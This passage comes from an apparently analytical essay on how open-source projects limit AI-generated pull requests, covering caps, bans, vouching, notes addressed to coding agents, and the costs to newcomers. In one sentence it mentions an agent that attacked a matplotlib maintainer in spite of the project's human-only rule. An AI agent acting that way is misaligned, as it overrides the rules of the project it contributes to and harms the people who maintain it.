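A cap on requests per person stops a few people from sending a lot, but most senders of slop send very little. Figures from Raskin and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much a cap could achieve. On average, about 16 people sent flagged requests to each of the 76 affected projects, or some 1,207 pairings of a person with a project. If every project had allowed each person only one request ever, about 1,207 of the 1,786 flagged requests would still have arrived, so even that extreme cap would have removed at most a third. At click, where 256 people sent 291 flagged requests, it would have removed about one in eight. GitHub's cap limits only how many requests are open at once, so it would remove fewer unless it made people more selective.

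Pull request limits, such as curl's limit of two, may make contributors more selective. GitHub argues in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* that people who are allowed only a few pull requests have to choose what they want reviewed. It adds that the cap does not stop someone from sending requests to hundreds of projects, and says it is exploring ways to catch that.

Restricting pull requests also pushes people towards the issue tracker. By the end of June, GitHub was also letting projects restrict who may open issues, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026). A project that turns on both restrictions shuts out anyone it doesn't already know, including users with valid bug reports.

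### Notes to agents

A few projects address coding agents directly. This can work because the agents usually read a repository's contribution guide or instruction file before they start, so they receive the project's instructions along with the user's request. The llama.cpp guidelines tell any agent without human oversight not to contribute, and to "EXCLUDE llama.cpp from your list of contribution targets" by updating its memory or configuration. The second instruction is aimed at agents, such as those built on OpenClaw, that keep notes between sessions and might otherwise return. DSPy, a library for building programs on language models, tells agents not to open pull requests and to have their user submit the work.

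A note telling AI agents a project's rules takes almost no effort to write, and maintainers don't have to be online when an agent reads it. It probably works best on agents whose users never thought about the rules. But an operator can give an agent contrary instructions, and matplotlib's human-only rule didn't stop the agent that attacked Shambaugh. Nobody seems to have tested how often agents obey these notes.

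Llama.cpp's maintainers tightened their rules six times between the end of November 2025 and late March 2026, each time closing a gap in the previous wording. They banned AI-generated descriptions in January and AI-generated issues and discussions in February, then limited new contributors to one open pull request in March and stated explicitly that violators could lose their accounts.

### Does an unenforceable ban reward lying?

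KDE, which makes a desktop environment for Linux, holds contributors responsible for what they commit and has no general ban on AI. Someone asked for one on its forum, in a thread titled *(Sorry to bring up a contentious topic) KDE & AI/LLM policy*. The main objection was that a skilled user's generated code can't be distinguished from handwritten code, so a ban would give that user a reason to lie. Unskilled users can't hide their use of AI, but KDE already turns most of them away because their changes don't work or they can't explain them. On this view, a ban would catch nobody new, and people who break it without consequence would learn to ignore other rules too.

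Suppose ten skilled programmers who use agents want to contribute to a project that bans agent use. Six respect the ban and go elsewhere, and four contribute without disclosing that they use agents. The project loses the six honest contributors and knows less about how its code was written than it would without the ban. Godot lost de Icaza's fixes this way because he was honest about using agents.

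Supporters of a ban in the thread replied that free software already depends on promises nobody can check. KDE can't tell whether a contributor wrote her patch on her employer's time. A ban on code she has no right to submit also "incentivises" lying, yet nobody proposes dropping that ban. SourceHut's ban relies on the same kind of trust. One participant was glad that AI users would have to lie, because he wanted the practice to be shameful.

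The comparison with licences is strong but has limits. A false statement about copied code can be discovered because the original exists and its owner may complain, whereas one about AI use may never be discovered if the code is good. Nearly everyone in free software also agrees that people shouldn't submit code they have no right to, but the Debian vote showed no such agreement about AI. Far fewer people will voluntarily follow a norm that half the contributors reject. This suggests that a ban works best in a project like Zig, whose contributors mostly joined knowing the rule, and worst in a large project with mixed views on AI.

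The better defence of a ban is that it saves maintainers time with careless contributors. A maintainer who can point to a written rule doesn't have to explain what is wrong with the code, and breaking the AI policy was the most common reason maintainers in the Raskin study gave for rejecting contributions. QEMU's old wording banned anything its maintainers *believed* to contain AI output, so they didn't need proof. But a project can get most of this benefit without a ban, by closing contributions whose authors can't explain them. Maintainers can point to that rule just as quickly, and they can check whether someone understands a change by asking a question about it, which is how Zig caught people who had denied using an LLM.

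Torvalds has argued that the kernel's documentation is for good actors, because people who send slop don't read it. The same applies to every written rule here, whether it is a ban on AI or only a request for disclosure. Automatic gates handle contributors who aren't willing to follow the rules.

### Who pays

Projects that reject contributions without proof of AI use will sometimes reject a human's work. Maintainers sometimes flagged a pull request only because it looked AI-generated, and bots gave that as their sole reason 54 times. Nobody knows how many of these judgements were wrong. A bot used by the browser extension Refined GitHub tells contributors to include a screenshot or video if they are human and tested the change. A human contributor can do that in a minute, but some changes have no visible effect to show.

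A project can lose a contributor even when it judges their work correctly. Hashimoto told SpecStory about someone who left the Ghostty community after harsh feedback on a poor pull request. He felt bad about it, and thought he would have been more patient ten years earlier, before bad contributions became so frequent. He also distinguishes well-meant slop from other slop by whether the person tried to understand the work, which a bot that reads account names can't detect.

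GitHub plans to let projects lift the cap automatically for people with older accounts, for members of an organisation, or for anyone who already has a merged pull request in the repository. A merged pull request is by far the best evidence of the three, since it shows that the project has accepted the person's work. Account age is easy to check and slow to fake, but it is a much poorer guide. It would exempt a developer with a ten-year-old account and a new agent, but not a student who joined last week to fix a bug that affects her.

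Newcomers also lose out where the rules on AI depend on who is contributing. *You can contribute if you* (2026), another study of policies, found five projects, including Ghostty and the data library Polars, that let trusted people use AI in ways outsiders may not. Six projects, among them LLVM and Firefox, set easy issues aside for newcomers to learn on. Both rules are sensible, but together they give a beginner easy practice and strict limits while the people she hopes to join work with agents. In a survey in *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), 80% of respondents agreed that AI support made them more comfortable about making a first contribution to open source. Some also felt that disclosing their use of AI would put them at a disadvantage.

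Robles and German consider the long-term costs of ending open contribution. Under open contribution, a user whose need the maintainers didn't share could improve a feature's chances by writing it herself, but in a closed project she can only ask for it. Invitation also favours people the maintainers already know or resemble, and future maintainers come from those invited. A small core team with good agents can look healthy for years while nobody outside it learns the code, and the problem appears when a member leaves. Robles and German want closed projects to train successors deliberately, since this will no longer happen on its own, rather than reopen pull requests and bring back the review load. Ghostty's vouching system still gives outsiders a way to contribute, though a shy person may find it harder to ask for approval than to send a patch.

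### What nobody has measured

Some projects report that the controls help. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a project for building AI agents, told GitHub that the cap had made his team want to review pull requests again. A maintainer of Homebrew, a package installer, said it let the project keep accepting outside contributions at a manageable level. GitHub chose these quotations to promote its own feature and gave no figures for the workload before and after.

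The closest thing to a measured effect of written policies comes from a 2026 study of 385 of them by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich, cited by Hora and colleagues. It linked adopting a policy with more disclosure, more engagement from maintainers and richer discussion in review. These results are encouraging, but richer discussion takes time, so maintainers of projects with a policy could have more work as easily as less.

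No published study appears to have measured whether vouching, caps or closure reduced the hours that maintainers spend, or how many good contributors these measures put off. Hora and colleagues call the second question open and plan to work on it. The monthly counts of flagged requests don't settle either question. They were nearly the same in May and July, before and after GitHub introduced its cap, but nobody recorded which projects had switched it on. A project that closes to outside contributions also drops out of the count whether or not its maintainers are better off. Curl's early requirement to declare AI use, one of the few controls with a reported outcome, failed.

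The data for a proper test probably exist. The cap became available in June 2026 and only some projects use it, so a researcher could compare those projects with similar ones that don't, before and after that month. The study could count the first-time contributors who came back and the requests that maintainers closed. It would still miss people who looked at a vouching page and gave up, because they leave no record.
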